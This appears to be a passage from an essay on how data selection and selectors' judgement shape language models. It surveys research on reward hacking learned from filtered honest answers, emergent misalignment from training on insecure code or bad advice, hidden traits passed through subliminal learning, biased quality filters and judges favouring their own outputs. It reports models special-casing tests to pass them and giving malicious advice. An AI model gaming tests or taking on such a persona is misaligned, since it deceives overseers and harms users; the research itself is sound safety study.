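Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, studied a case in which the selector checks for exactly the behaviour it wants to prevent. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as exploiting the test. They then built a training set in three steps:

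1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and that it would get no reward otherwise. It exploited the tests in 28% of its answers.
2. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any exploits that remained. A language model did the judging, and the researchers caught two or three special cases it had missed.
3. They trained the model on the honest answers, without the prompt that had encouraged exploits.

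The trained model exploited the tests significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Exploitation fell when the researchers trained on honest answers and left the encouraging prompt in place.

Training on honest answers reportedly increased exploitation of the tests nearly as much as ordinary training on answers that all exploited them. A commenter objected that the ordinary training had kept the prompt encouraging exploitation, so it partly taught the model to follow that prompt. The objection makes the size of the effect harder to judge, but it doesn't explain the increase.

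The researchers attribute this to reasoning about the tests in the honest answers. In half of the reasoning passages the model mentioned a test case, in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model notices that a test expects the wrong minimum of three numbers, considers a workaround, and then writes a correct program. Training on such passages with the prompt removed teaches a model to think about getting round the tests without being asked.

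Some invented figures show how this could outweigh the honest endings. Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers. It exploits the tests in 25% of those answers and 2% of the rest, so its overall rate of exploiting them is about 4%. If training raises the share of answers with such thoughts to 60% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to about 16%. Training on honest endings should also weaken the link between the thought and the exploit, so the result depends on which change is larger.

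Results with other models fit this account. The same training set raised exploitation in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already exploited tests often. In every model, removing the prompt still led to more exploitation than leaving it in. The increase was largest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, so subliminal learning may have added to the effect. Training on the programs without the reasoning would separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not try it. They used only 146 training examples and one kind of task. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests.

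The same procedure can also pass on something good, as it did when Kutasov and colleagues generated answers with an instruction to think about ethics and then removed the instruction.

### Narrow faults and broad misconduct

Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this emergent misalignment. A selector could easily have kept these flawed examples, since a program with a security flaw may pass every test of whether it works.

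*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtle mistakes, which a reader would be less likely to catch, caused slightly more misconduct than absurd ones.

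Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after training. One pattern, which they call a toxic persona, had become more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the trained models suppressed such answers. The bad examples apparently strengthened a character that the model could already write.

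A small set of good examples can reverse this. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI further fine-tuned a model that had been trained on insecure code, and 200 good examples fully suppressed its misconduct on their tests. Good examples from unrelated subjects also worked. But a model can stop showing a behaviour and still be able to produce it, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that Wang and colleagues lean towards describing the repair as suppression when the good examples come from another subject.

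Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the original result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences. For a sentence about a friend's betrayal, one secure-code model wrote about ending the friendship, while its insecure-code counterpart wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the original study's misconduct rate was 20% on eight questions its researchers had picked because they drew interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

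Other groups found the effect more widely. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misconduct rates between 16.67% and 35% in every model and subject it tested. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found susceptibility ranging across almost its whole scale. The two newest models were the least susceptible, but there was no steady trend towards safer models. Differences in the training examples and tests may explain part of the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues got less misconduct from insecure code than from bad advice.

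### Judging outputs one at a time

In all three cases, a selector judges each output separately, while the learner fits the process that produced them all. With μ for the original model and R for the keep-or-discard reward, as before, let x be the letter and p the drafting prompt. For each letter, training moves the learner towards

π(y | x) = μ(y | x, p) × R(y) / (share of drafts kept)

The selector controls R, which removes some answers but leaves the rest in their original proportions to one another. If the prompt makes a phrase twice as common among acceptable answers, it will be twice as common among the kept ones. The learner then has to reproduce those proportions without seeing p.

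A difference too small to notice in one output can be clear across thousands. Suppose a test that guesses from a single list whether its author loved cats is right only 51% of the time. That is too little evidence to justify discarding a list. But if the test's errors were independent, the majority result across 10,000 lists from one teacher would be right about 98% of the time.

Something similar may happen with insecure code. Suppose 5% of a careful programmer's answers contain a hidden flaw, compared with 50% of a saboteur's. The saboteur is then ten times as likely to write one flawed answer, and a thousand times as likely to write three in a row. One flawed answer could still be a careful programmer's bad luck, but three are much harder to explain that way. A language model need not reason this way, but a character who habitually writes flawed code fits 6,000 flawed answers better than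 a careful one.

Premise 1 of the circularity objection requires mostly good replies, but the first two experiments show that good outputs are not always enough. The selectors also needed to know how the outputs had been made. Better judgement about each output would not have helped, because the lists were just numbers and the programs were honest.

### Changing the process

Changing the source model is the most direct remedy for subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect requires shared starting parameters, so the advice team could take its drafts from an unrelated model. This has a drawback, because Zhang and colleagues found that learners benefit most from answers close to what they would have written themselves. Changing the model also doesn't remove anything the text itself conveys, as the increase in GPT-4o's exploitation shows.

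Rewriting the outputs can also help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the outputs destroyed the hidden signal. An editor who paraphrased the team's replies might remove such a signal, but would presumably preserve any bias in what the replies recommended.

The team can also change the prompts. The simplest safeguard is to draft examples without any instruction the team would not want the model to absorb. If it has already used one, leaving it in the training examples may be safer than deleting it, as it was for Azarbal and colleagues. Inoculation prompting goes further by adding an instruction that asks for the fault in the examples, so that the model learns to associate the fault with the instruction. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about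 3%, but that targeted prompts could still bring the misconduct back. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the method made two of six models in other experiments more willing to misbehave on request.

Changing a model's context can hide a trait without removing it. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, using an opening instruction that called the model ChatGPT. Wolves appeared in 97.9% of the model's answers about its favourite animal when it was given the same instruction, compared with 13.0% with no instruction and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. A team that tested the model only with the usual instruction would have missed its preference for wolves.

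Stopping training earlier may prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the task before it became misaligned. On average, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the task. However, they needed a test for misaligned behaviour and a comparison model trained on secure code to find that copy. One of the models they stopped early also still behaved like the fully trained version when given hostile prompts.

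Finally, the team can examine the whole set instead of each reply. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from a dataset, even when a student trained on that dataset hardly changes. The method has worked on instructions planted for research, but nobody has shown that it would find one about making people write in again. The team could also train a trial copy and see how it answers people who say they no longer need advice. If somebody kept the drafting prompt, reading it would be quicker.

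## Whose judgement goes into the selection?

Whoever wrote the drafting prompt influenced the advice team's hundred replies, perhaps without reading any of them. The people who chose the original model's training text also influenced the replies. The web is too large for anyone to choose text page by page, so developers often train a filter on text they already consider good.

### A filter for good writing

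For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from a random sample of the web, and used it to select pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. Their popular pages were ones linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The standard of quality therefore came partly from Reddit's users, 71% of whom were male in 2016, and from Wikipedia's editors and the books' authors.

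To find out whose writing the filter favours, the researchers collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which gave them similar texts by people from different backgrounds. They ran each article through the filter, which estimates the probability that a text is high quality. Larger schools had higher average scores, as did schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas.

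Each of these effects was modest when the researchers held the others constant, but they add up. A doubling of local house prices raised the average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. Suppose one school is in a wholly urban county and 60% of local adults have degrees. Another has a quarter as many students, in a county that is 70% rural, where 20% of local adults have degrees and houses cost a quarter as much. On the researchers' estimates, the first school would score about 10 points higher. The subject of an article could matter even more, since opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

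Better-funded schools may publish better articles, so their higher scores don't prove that the filter is wrong. Comparisons with other measures of quality give stronger evidence. The filter scored articles from unreliable news outlets as highly as articles from reliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores correlated with the examiners' marks at only 0.12 and depended far more on the question being answered. It scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below Pulitzer-winning non-fiction, and even below fan fiction from another collection.

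The filter evidently measures how closely a text resembles its reference texts, which is only loosely related to accuracy or literary merit. The schools were not a random sample, since they all used the same website template. The researchers also did not train a model on filtered text to see how much the bias matters. But the people who built the original filter didn't need to have any opinion about rural schools. They decided that Wikipedia, books and popular pages were good, and as a result the filter favoured some schools over others.

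### Hiring people to judge

OpenAI relied more directly on human judgement for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank the model's outputs. The researchers tested candidates by having them flag sensitive text, rank outputs and answer delicate prompts. They looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and for answers they would grade 6 out of 7. They also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise, and made the final choice subjectively.

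The researchers also wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. During training, they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed this order for the final evaluation. The trained model sometimes hedged on simple questions with a fairly clear answer, and the researchers suspect this was because they had asked labellers to reward humility about what the model knows.

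InstructGPT's screened labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second, unscreened group agreed 77% of the time, so the screening did not produce a more unanimous team. In the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their hired labellers made the same choice only 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries, where guessing would have given 25%. The tasks differ too much to compare these rates directly with InstructGPT's.

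Even high agreement would have been weak evidence of good judgement, since the researchers had picked the labellers partly for agreeing with them. To save money, OpenAI also had only one contractor label most comparisons, so most of the data don't show whether another contractor would have disagreed.

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI had instead written down the values first. They chose eight sensitive topics and stated a position on each. On human characteristics, for example, they wanted the model to treat beauty and likeability as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer composed the answers. For ten questions on topics where the model had done badly, they gave the writer outlines to follow. In a first attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself,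 and the resulting model wrote poorly.

Human raters found that GPT-3 models of various sizes gave answers closer to the stated positions after training on the 80 answers, and the largest models improved most. Memorisation alone does not explain the improvement, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set. But the raters judged only how well an answer matched a position, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the position itself.

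Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions reflect one cultural viewpoint, based on American and international human rights law. They add that the method could in theory support nearly any position, because GPT-3's training data was so broad. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) says it is critical, with such a method, to consider the values and experiences of the engineers, the writers and, above all, the evaluators.

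Both projects are now part of the field's history, and models do much of the work that OpenAI gave to contractors. Some developers explain how. In 2026, for example, Kutasov and colleagues published the procedure behind Anthropic's advice dataset, so a reader can trace the judgement in it to the people who wrote the constitution and to a particular model. But in 2025, *Preference Leakage*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, noted that most language models come without any disclosure of their training data.

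### Models that favour their own

A model that selects demonstrations may prefer the ones it wrote. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, in random order and without their authors' names. For each answer, the researchers computed

bias = (average rank from the other seven models) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

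Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means the model placed its own answer higher than the others did. All the ranks are for the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes well. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Removing the list of grading criteria did not eliminate the bias, and revealing the authors' names reduced it by only about 0.09 places. In simulated patient consultations, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

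The measure slightly exaggerates the effect, because a model that moves its own answer up the ranking also pushes the others down. If all eight models promoted their own answers equally, each would be moving its answer up by about 1.07 places.

A model that disagrees with the others about its own answer could also be right. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) calls a model's preference for its own output legitimate when independent judges also prefer that output, and illegitimate when they prefer its rival's. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly compares the scores a model gives its own answers with "gold" judgements of them. Both methods require judges somebody already trusts, so they move the problem of the criterion from the model to those judges.

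Li and colleagues found that models also favour other models that have trained on their answers, which they call preference leakage. They had three large models, the teachers, each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model, a student, on each set of answers. The teachers then judged contests between pairs of students. For each student in a pair, the researchers computed

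(win rate when its own teacher judges − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average covers both students' teachers, and then took the mean of the two results. For example, a student that wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when its rival's teacher judges has an average of 50% and a result of 20%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers, the score was 23.6% for one small model and 27.9% for another. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero for both. The near-zero scores don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judge fairly, since two judges with the same bias would also give the same verdicts.

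The researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation of the writer to the judge | Preference leakage |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same developer | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' writing, but a small classifier could identify which of three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on subjective tasks such as writing.

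Giving advice is probably one of the subjective tasks. If the team uses the same model to draft the example replies, choose among them and test the finished adviser, a good result may mean only that the adviser writes like that model. A model from another developer would be a better evaluator, although both models could share faults learned from similar training text.

### Electing exemplars

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) propose that a machine could watch moral exemplars, infer the reward that best explains their conduct, and learn to pursue that reward itself. They suggest that each "cultural zone" could choose its own exemplars democratically, perhaps beginning with figures from Plutarch or religious texts.

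Berberich and Diepold concede that a machine could not learn reliably from records of historical exemplars, because the records are too few and describe situations too unlike ours. They suggest instead recording a large number of ordinary people as they act in a set of test situations. These people would not always act well, but Berberich and Diepold expect them to behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded.

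An election would decide who the exemplars are, but it wouldn't show that they are good. Athenians who admired slave owners could have elected them as exemplars. Somebody would also have to draw the borders of each cultural zone, and a minority within a zone might have to live with machines modelled on people it has good reason to fear.

Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, add checks on the exemplars. In their proposal, a "deciding group" selects people it judges to be virtuous. To help it choose, they point to four virtues that another researcher distilled from AI ethics guidelines: justice, honesty, responsibility and care. Developers then keep only those of the exemplars' actions that comply with specific rules, which somebody has fixed in advance as duties. Finally, a review board removes more actions after considering their foreseeable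 consequences.

Much of the circularity objection applies to this approach, because the exemplars' actions are judged against the rules before the machine learns from them, as Kant required. Even the exemplars themselves are chosen using a list of virtues drawn up beforehand, whereas Zagzebski would have begun with admiration. The exemplars still contribute something, because the rules may permit many replies to the woman with the dishonest colleague, and a wise person's reply could show which is kind. But if an exemplar does something admirable that the rules forbid, the machine will never learn from it, even if the rule needs correcting.

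### Judging well and having the right to choose

These proposals try to answer both whether a selector judges well and whether the selector has the standing to choose for other people. A doctor may know which treatment is best for a patient and still have no right to impose it, while a properly elected committee has the right to choose the site of a town's new school but may choose a terrible one. The circularity objection is about judging well, so even a complete answer to it would not explain why the advice team should decide what thousands of strangers hear about their dilemmas.

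Asking many people does not automatically settle either question. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' moral verdicts about short descriptions of situations. Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised this approach to machine ethics, partly because such labels record what the workers happened to think, whereas readers will take the model's answers as rulings on what is right. The workers also had no mandate from those readers.

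The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that developers should look for fair principles that people with widely differing moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* cites his argument and acknowledges how far InstructGPT fell short of that goal. The model reflected the preferences of its labellers, of the researchers who instructed them, and of customers from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. The researchers do not claim that any of these groups was the right one to consult.

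Designing a fair procedure also takes judgement, since somebody has to decide who takes part and how much each person's view counts. The InstructGPT researchers suggest, for instance, that a minority's preferences might deserve extra weight when a text affects that minority most. But people who disagree about a case can often agree on what procedure would be fair. Two counsellors who would give the woman opposite advice may both accept that neither should decide alone for everyone who uses the model. They might agree to show her both replies, or to publish the standard they used so that others can challenge it.

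The researchers also suggest training models that can adapt to the values of different groups. The woman could then pick an adviser that shares her community's values. Its advice would also affect her colleague and their employer, who would have had no part in choosing the adviser.
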